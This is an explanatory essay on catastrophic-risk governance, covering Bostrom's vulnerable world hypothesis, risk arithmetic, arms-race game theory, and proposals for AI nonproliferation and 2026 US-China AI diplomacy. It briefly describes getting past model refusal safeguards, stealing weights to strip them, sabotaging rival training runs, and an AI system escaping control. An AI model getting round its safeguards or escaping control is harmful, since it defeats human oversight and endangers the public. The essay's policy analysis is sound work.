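# Catastrophic-risk governance: institutions for technologies whose possible harm grows with human power

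## The claim that failure costs more as human power grows

Catastrophic-risk governance consists of the laws, institutions and working habits that societies use to try to prevent, contain and recover from very large disasters. In this field, a catastrophe is an event, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that harms a large share of humanity or world output. Most safety rules deal with smaller losses, and many were written only after those losses occurred. Parliament, for example, required London to be rebuilt in brick and stone after the fire of 1666. People who work on catastrophic risk doubt that societies can keep learning from disasters only after they happen. They argue that as people gain more power over nature and each other, the greatest possible harm from an accident, attack or breakdown also grows.

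People often mean different things by this claim. It has at least four versions, each of which needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Four versions of the claim

The version of this claim that gets the most attention is about the damage one person or small group can do. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and neural networks, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a deeper understanding of the world leads to more powerful technology. That technology lets ordinary individuals do more, for good and ill. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway, but he did not threaten humanity. Nielsen asks how much more damage one deranged person could do as technology advances.

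Some people want to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes to bring about the apocalypse its leaders had predicted. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a historian's statement that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and much of that gap was due to its lack of skill. People now worry that artificial intelligence could supply the skill. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that unskilled and disturbed individuals stand to gain the most from AI help, and that biology is the worst area because defence there is so difficult, in a passage carried by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

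Failure can also spread further because the world is more connected. In *A fault in our design*, Colin Dickey describes how the Charles Mallory, a fast new ship, carried smallpox from San Francisco to Honolulu in February 1853 after a crossing of only 13 days. On slower ships, the disease had run its course before they reached land. This time the ship arrived while the disease could still spread, and an epidemic swept Oahu and reached other islands. A breakdown that spreads from one part of a connected system to the rest is called a systemic failure.

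Dependence on technology is a separate reason that losses grow, though it tends to accompany connection. In September 1859, the largest solar storm then on record lit up skies as far south as Honolulu and disturbed some telegraph wires, but did little else. Dickey cites a 2008 National Research Council report that estimated the United States would need four to ten years and trillions of dollars to recover from a storm of the same size today. The power grid's large transformers burn out especially easily. In this version of the claim, the hazard stays constant but the loss grows because more of life depends on electricity.

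David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, puts some arithmetic behind this. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours. A modern one needs satellite positioning, chips from a distant factory, and remote servers that help decide when to water the corn. Suppose a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability F_i, independently of the others. Then the chance that the system fails is

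1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N).

If every part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a farm with three parts has about a 3 per cent chance of failing that year, and a farm with a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. But if each of the hundred parts has an equally reliable spare that fails independently, the farm's yearly risk drops to about 1 per cent. So complexity alone doesn't make a system likely to fail, and Manheim grants that modern computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. He worries that most industries reward efficiency and give up their backups.

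The remaining version of the claim concerns learning by trial and error, which works only if enough people survive each error in good enough shape to use what they learned from it. The De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and several broke up in mid-air. The manufacturer strengthened the cabin. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats the crashes as brutally effective feedback. The industry has since cut deaths per passenger by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years.

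American bomb designers came close to that condition. In 1954 they expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test, their predecessors had calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which would have left nobody alive to correct the mistake. They correctly concluded that it would not.

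Evidence for one version of the claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Studies of accidents and linked infrastructure give good reason to think that failures spread. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this is a much weaker claim than that humanity could never recover, which would require separate evidence about what stops the spread, who survives and what they can rebuild. The versions also call for different safeguards. Locking up dangerous materials does not protect against a solar storm, and stockpiling spare transformers is no use if the first error ends the world.

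### From von Neumann to the urn

The general worry is about as old as the atomic bomb. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as an early expression of it. Russell was speaking of nuclear war. In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) extended the argument to technology as a whole.

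Von Neumann, a mathematician then serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that industry had made large operations faster while human reaction times and habits had stayed much the same, so people used the extra speed to act over larger areas rather than to finish sooner. For two centuries there was always more room to expand, which relieved the resulting strain, but by the 1950s that room was running out. He wrote that the globe had become "both undersized and underorganized", because the effects of a new weapon or a scheme to alter the climate could reach any point on it, while political authority still ended at national borders. He also feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

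Von Neumann saw no way to ban only the harmful inventions. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". A ban would also need an authority able to enforce it everywhere, and a world with such an authority would already have solved its international problems. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, though he declined to predict a war. Nuclear arsenals did grow beyond anything he had seen, and the superpowers never used them on each other. That record may reflect luck or people's ability to adapt. Von Neumann leaned a little towards adaptation. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and called for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

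### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) defined the worry clearly enough for people to debate it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but, so far, no black one.

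Bostrom thinks luck explains the record so far. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Getting rid of all glass would hardly have been possible either. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make.

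The hypothesis, in its exact form, is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
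2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect what all states share, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

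Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Bostrom set this threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how states police their citizens and deal with each other, and he thinks that something short of extinction would be. Showing that humanity would survive some disaster therefore does not count against the hypothesis.

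Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and gives each a scenario.

- Type-1 is "easy nukes". Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring about devastation. Ease and destructiveness trade off here. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might escape; if the same team and the same year produced a pathogen able to kill billions, civilisation would probably not last long.
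- Type-2a is "safe first strike". A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Missile submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because neither side could hope to destroy the other's fleet in a first attack. Had they been easy to track, and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike before the other did.
- Type-2b is "worse global warming". A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving and heating could have been leading to a rise of 15 or 20 degrees.
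- Type-0 is "surprising strangelets". A physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Nobody wanted this and nobody was racing a rival; even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, because they misjudged the risk. Physicists' analyses give this particular accident a negligible chance, but then the Castle Bravo designers had an analysis as well.

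Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis predicts doom only if the condition after "unless" is not met, and his remedies of much stronger policing and global governance are meant to meet it.

The urn model does leave something out. It considers inventions one ball at a time, so it has little to offer on connection or dependence, where no single invention is the culprit. Manheim therefore proposes a fifth type, in which white and grey balls simply pile up. In his version, if technological development continues indefinitely, systems become so fragile that a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty. That is a strong claim, and he says what would refute it: new technology that favours robustness over efficiency in all the critical systems, wealth so abundant that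 spare capacity costs next to nothing, or failures that become easy to foresee. I̶t̶ 

takes only one of these to break the argument.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) named a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arrive, even under present institutions. He saw a continuum between the two, and by 2026 he held that we should ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true or false. On his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at far lower cost.

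This question seems more useful for governance, because a government can ask whether a given measure makes the world less vulnerable than it was last year, whereas nobody can inspect the urn. However, the spectrum has no units. Nielsen's placement of three dates on it is an informed judgement, and it would be hard to disprove a claim that 2026 belongs lower than 1960.

### A calculation with many actors

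The single-actor version is the easiest to quantify. Suppose that E people are each able to cause a disaster, and that each independently has a probability P of doing so in a given year, whether by malice or by mistake. Let P be 1 in 100,000. The probability of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − (1 − P)^E, which is Manheim's formula applied to people instead of parts.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Time until the chance reaches one half |
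|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | about 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 69 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | about 7 years |
| 100,000 | 63% | about 8 months |

No one is more dangerous in the lower rows of the table than in the upper ones. The last row gives 63 per cent rather than 100 because the predicted rate of one disaster a year is an average, so some years would have two or three and others none.

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a general formula for this risk. If E people each have a yearly chance P of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through y years without one is (1 − P)^(E·y), and the chance of disaster reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(E·P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biology, he counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic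 techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If all of them had access to a civilisation-ending technique, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of setting it off, the chance of disaster would reach one half in about 39 years.

The conclusion depends mostly on that "if", and no such technique is known. Writing papers about genes is also much easier than making and delivering a weapon, which Sotos accepts when he restricts E to actors who can do both. His model holds E and P constant and assumes that the first trigger ends civilisation. In practice, defences improve and colleagues notice warning signs. Sotos treats a good defence as a reduction in E.

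Another difficulty is that nobody knows P. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with 100,000 actors the chance of a disaster in the coming year falls from 63 per cent to 43 per cent, because there is an even chance that P is zero. A decade without a disaster would then be strong evidence that P is zero. Even with this uncertainty, other things equal, spreading a destructive capability to more people raises the risk, and raises it steeply while the risk is still small.

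Halving the number of actors reduces the risk less when there are very many of them. Going from 100,000 actors to 50,000 lowers the yearly risk from 63 to 39 per cent, but halving a million leaves it above 99 per cent. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to use a black ball, would cut the total risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody can say in advance how destructive a black ball would be.

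### Three scales, and choices that clash between them

Risk can be assessed at three scales: the individual (a person or household), the organisational (a firm, laboratory or agency) and the societal (a state or the world). A choice that is sensible at one scale can be dangerous at another.

A hypothetical electricity company keeps a spare transformer, which costs it $1 million a year. Its working transformer has a 1 in 50 chance of failing in any year. Without the spare, a failure would cost the company $5 million in lost sales and its customers $200 million in spoiled food, shut factories and closed hospitals. The spare is worth only $100,000 a year to the company (a fiftieth of $5 million), so a competent manager would sell it, even though it is worth $4.1 million a year to the company and its customers together. Economists call the customers' share of the loss an externality, a cost that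 falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it.

If nine neighbouring companies face the same choice, each manager reasons that a neighbour could lend a spare in an emergency. That makes selling look even better, and soon there are no spares to lend. The region can cope with ordinary breakdowns because they come one at a time. But a solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859 could burn out many transformers at once, and the ten companies' decisions, each reasonable on its own, would then lead to a very long blackout. Households can prepare by buying a generator and some tinned food, but they have no way to replace the transformers.

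In Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, the same clash arises between individuals and the world. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to persuade that many people. That figure is a guess, but air pollution and overfishing have the same structure.

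Private and public interests sometimes align. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when a failure harms the customer immediately and the customer can see its cause, as with toasters and aeroplanes. They do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties. A catastrophe that a technology's builders caused by accident would mostly harm third parties, and the builders might no longer exist to compensate them.

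### Four positions

The main proposals differ over where to intervene. Supporters of central prevention want states to be able to stop anyone within their borders from carrying out mass destruction, and to bind each other by agreements that hold even when they conflict with vital interests. Supporters of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, keep working and recover, expect prevention to fail sometimes and want defences and backups spread across households, organisations and states. A third group would oversee the organisations that build dangerous technology, because a few laboratories and firms have the capability before anyone else does. A fourth would use liability and insurance to make those who create a risk pay for it, which would give a manager a reason to keep a spare transformer, for example.

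## The case for central prevention: control within states and agreement between them

Most criminal law punishes people after they have done harm. Punishment cannot bring back a murder victim, but the prospect of prison deters enough people for ordinary life to go on. Supporters of central prevention think deterrence is inadequate for the worst harms. Someone who wants to die along with everyone else does not fear prison, and a country that has lost much of its population may have no courts left. If one successful attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, they argue, someone must be able to stop attempts before they succeed.

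Bostrom reaches this conclusion by elimination. He lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world so that a dangerous invention does not end in devastation. Humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives would each help a little, but neither would be nearly enough.

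### Why the milder remedies fall short

Halting technological development altogether would require governments to end almost all inventive work everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless in practice, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He is more hopeful about giving up a few dangerous lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also reduce the energy and space a bomb-maker needs, and a smaller plant is easier to hide.

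More generally, Bostrom wants researchers and funders to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This could help even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order matters. He argues that even a month's delay is worth having if every month without a defence carries a risk. This is his reply to scientists, who sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. But delay doesn't solve the problem in the long run if the defence is impossible to build, or far harder to build than the weapon.

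Changing motives would do little to reduce the risk from the apocalyptic residual, since Bostrom guesses that even halving the group would barely lower the total risk. The approach works better while few people have the capability. When a technique is new and needs a specialised laboratory, employers can screen their staff, as American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must. But Bostrom points out that an attacker can look for a job in a country with laxer rules, and that the checks mainly guard samples of microbes, although knowledge of how to make them increasingly matters more. Motives also matter a good deal between states, since there are few of them. If two nuclear rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would worry much about a first strike.

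Governments could also keep dangerous knowledge secret, restrict access to the materials, threaten attackers with punishment, or require more caution. Secrecy is hard to arrange without spreading the secret. If Szilard had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet, or say nothing and fail to convince them. Restricting materials works only while they are scarce, and punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Caution at one laboratory does little good if another repeats its experiment carelessly a year later.

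Bostrom rejects all of these measures as general solutions. That is a strict test, because a measure that dealt with half of all possible black balls would fail it. People who would be glad to halve the risk can therefore accept everything he says about these measures and still want to start with them, and perhaps do nothing more.

### From policing to global governance

If none of this is enough, the state has to catch people while they are still preparing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be more than 8,300 of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Suppose that 8,300 people could each build a bomb able to destroy a city. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would miss 83, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent would miss eight. If the weapon were a pathogen able to kill billions, one miss would be too many, and no police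 force comes close to preventing murder that reliably.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what might work. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station. An officer there can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse.

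Bostrom estimates that if the price of monitoring fell to about US$140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population that is nearly $1.2 trillion a year, less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces. He thinks the system might save money overall, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

The $140 figure illustrates where falling prices might lead, and money may not be the main obstacle. If the software wrongly flagged each person just once a year, officers would have to review about 23 million false alarms a day. Growing a pathogen for a weapon also involves many of the same movements as growing it for a vaccine. Bostrom accepts that feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from permitted work.

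Surveillance at home also does not restrain a government that is itself the danger. Bostrom suspects it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. And if a single attacker with a pathogen could kill billions, one country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would leave everyone exposed. So he turns to global governance, in the form of an institution that could order every state to give up a weapon and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep an arsenal in case a state cheated.

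Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a real threat appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass murder. That could leave only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Treaties are slow too. The superpowers lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet disarmament remained limited. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, though he admits that a future tyrant could use it.

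Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He doesn't judge whether they would be good all things considered. Nor does he recommend building the Panopticon, and he gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose. Police would need only the power to stop acts that nearly everybody opposes, and a global authority would need to settle only those disputes in which failure means devastation. But his argument doesn't require that authority to be legitimate. He says that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would do.

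### Nonproliferation and its three pillars

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, running background checks on some laboratory staff, and making suppliers find out who their customers are. These are forms of nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous capability out of most hands by controlling materials, equipment, knowledge or access. One can support nonproliferation without accepting the vulnerable world hypothesis or requiring everyone to wear a camera.

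*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a three-part nonproliferation plan for AI, meant to stop terrorists from using capable models to make bioweapons or attack power grids and water supplies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data.

Compute security means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium, because the computing power used to train a model is the best single guide to what it can do (they cite a correlation above 95 per cent with benchmark scores). Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would make sure that owners disposed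 of obsolete ones. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several landmarks. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down.

The obvious way to evade chip controls is smuggling. For example, a buyer in Singapore could get chips under a valid licence and send them on to China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect their measures to reduce the number of working chips that are diverted, but they don't promise perfect security. Customers can also use chips without possessing them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

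Information security protects research ideas and, above all, model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Hackers may steal the weights, and so may employees, either because a foreign government pressured them during a visit home or because they believe everyone should have the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and disaffected insiders, but they don't think a company can realistically keep out a superpower. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad.

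Some advocates of central prevention worry more about publication than theft. A company can release its model's weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. These advocates want governments to agree never to allow this for models as capable as an expert virologist. Without such a rule, the risk grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take an irreversible step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it.

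The third pillar, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, consists of safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt it when its internal processing involves weapons. Scientists who need the blocked capabilities can get access after proving who they are. Some models withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. This pillar also depends on the other two, because a user who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

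Nuclear control has an advantage here because every nuclear bomb requires fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody can copy these materials, and producing them takes large, conspicuous facilities. Training a frontier model similarly takes thousands of scarce chips, which is the resemblance Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Someone who wants to misuse AI can train a dangerous model, get a copy of one, or trick a model that belongs to somebody else, and needs only one of these routes to be open.

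The barrier also falls over time, because better training methods let developers get the same result with less computing power. Controlling chips therefore delays the spread of a capability. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

Even so, rivals can share an interest in nonproliferation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. It did so out of self-interest, because terrorists might otherwise have got them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that China would similarly benefit from tracking its own chips.

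### A race between two states

The United States and China both want to keep weapons from terrorists, but they find it harder to agree when each sees the other as the danger. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment based on the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. In it, calculations leave a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the question would take ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would want the whole world to wait, but they might well go ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

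A simple game shows when two states will race even though both would do better by holding back. States A and B each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each state that races also imposes an expected loss of c on both, where c is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The table lists A's result first.

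| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −c, 5 − c |
| A races | 5 − c, −c | 1 − 2c, 1 − 2c |

If B holds back, A gets 5 − c by racing and 3 by holding back, so A's gain from racing is 2 − c. If B races, A gets 1 − 2c by racing and −c by holding back, so A's gain from racing is 1 − c. The payoffs are the same for B with the roles reversed.

When c is below 1, both of these gains are positive, so racing is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other state does. At c = 0.5, both states race and end up with nothing, although each could have had 3.

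When c is between 1 and 2, each state wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. At c = 1.5, a lone racer gets 3.5 and its rival gets −1.5, so each state wants the other to hold back and has a reason to look committed to racing. If both race, each gets −2.

When c is above 2, holding back is dominant. Each state gets 3, and neither needs a treaty to make it behave.

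Even a very dangerous technology may not bring rivals together by itself, because states act on what they believe c to be, and their beliefs can differ. Suppose A thinks c is 3 and B thinks it is 0.5. A holds back and B races. A then expects a payoff of −3, but joining the race would lower it to −5. A's best hope is to persuade B of the danger, but B may suspect A of exaggerating to slow B down while A catches up.

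When c is below 2, an agreement can help if somebody enforces it. Suppose that inspectors catch a lone racer with probability d, and that other states then impose a penalty worth f. A state does better by showing restraint than by racing alone if d × f is greater than 2 − c, so the penalty can be smaller when both sides already fear the consequences of racing. If c is 0.5 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 3, which is as much as mutual restraint is worth. If c is 1.8 and the detection rate is the same, a penalty of just over 0.4 is enough.

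The game assumes that a second racer adds as much danger as the first, which is wrong for Bostrom's example. If a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, one test is enough, so a second bomb project adds no danger. The expected loss is then c whether one state races or both do. If B races, A gets 1 − c by racing too and −c by holding back, so it races however large c is. When c is above 2, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Even two governments that fully believe in the danger could then end up racing, because each needs evidence that the other has stopped. Inspection matters more in this version of the game, which may well be more realistic for AI if rival developers use similar methods with the same hidden flaw.

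Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already have a substitute for inspection, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival close to dominance would sabotage its rival's project. It might start by bribing an insider or quietly corrupting a training run, then attack the cooling system, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. In the game, the threat of sabotage makes the prize of 5 less certain. If c is 0.5 and a project stopped by sabotage gains nothing and harms nobody, a one-in-three chance of sabotage is enough to make racing alone no better than mutual restraint.

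That calculation leaves out retaliation, which could be much worse than losing the race. It also assumes that a spy can tell a dangerous training run from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise these difficulties and advise governments to build data centres far from cities, state in advance how they would escalate, and open their projects to inspection. So even a plan that relies on sabotage works better with a good deal of cooperation.

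### What nuclear arms control achieved

Governments have tried to escape a race of this kind before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began. Each feared being the only one to hold back. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control, but they no longer had much influence. The plan failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1986 the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads.

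The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a more modest bargain that came into force in 1970, did better. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, because several countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

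The agency's inspectors used to concentrate on measuring, sealing and filming material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. In countries that choose to adopt it, inspectors have wider access and can take environmental samples.

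The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while expanding a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Hendrycks and colleagues use this convention as a guide for their proposed ban on releasing virologist models. Its history suggests that a shared interest in a ban is not enough when nobody can check whether states are complying.

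The nuclear record is better evidence for stopping the spread of weapons than for ending an arms race. Inspections helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but inspectors had a scarce material they could count, and both superpowers wanted other states to go without nuclear weapons. The superpowers restrained their own arms building much later and to a much smaller degree.

### Where agreement on AI stood at the end of 2026

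At the beginning of December 2026, the United States and China had no treaty that limited what either could do with AI. Presidents Trump and Xi had talked about guardrails earlier in the year and signed nothing, as Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out. Their September summit in Washington produced more. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold its next exchange in November, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The eighth deliverable was a pair of giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.)

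This commits the two governments to talk. The published wording doesn't define an incident or require either side to report one. Each government can tell whether the other answers a message, but not what the other has left out. Still, a hotline is useful if an AI system that has escaped control looks like an attack from abroad. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

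The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Verification would be very hard, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just pressed the button. The two governments would also have to agree on which operations are major.

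It is unclear how far either side believes in the danger, and that belief matters most in the game. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described officials holding a first dialogue while Trump rejected guardrails in public. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. These are the actions of a government that is still racing, though it could also want some rules for the race.

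Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call of 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting systems down, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, quotes CeSIA, a French safety group, as saying that the call lacks teeth. An outside tester could check a model or a shutdown mechanism only if the company allowed it, and the signatories decide for themselves when outside testing is appropriate.

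Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. His appeal is not binding. Independent oversight would go further than anything in the Paris Call, but governments would first have to decide what the overseers may see.

Proposals for a binding treaty are more specific. Hendrycks and colleagues want a narrow ban on releasing the weights of expert-level virologist models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published a much broader draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members cap the computing power used to train any model and keep large stocks of AI chips in monitored facilities.

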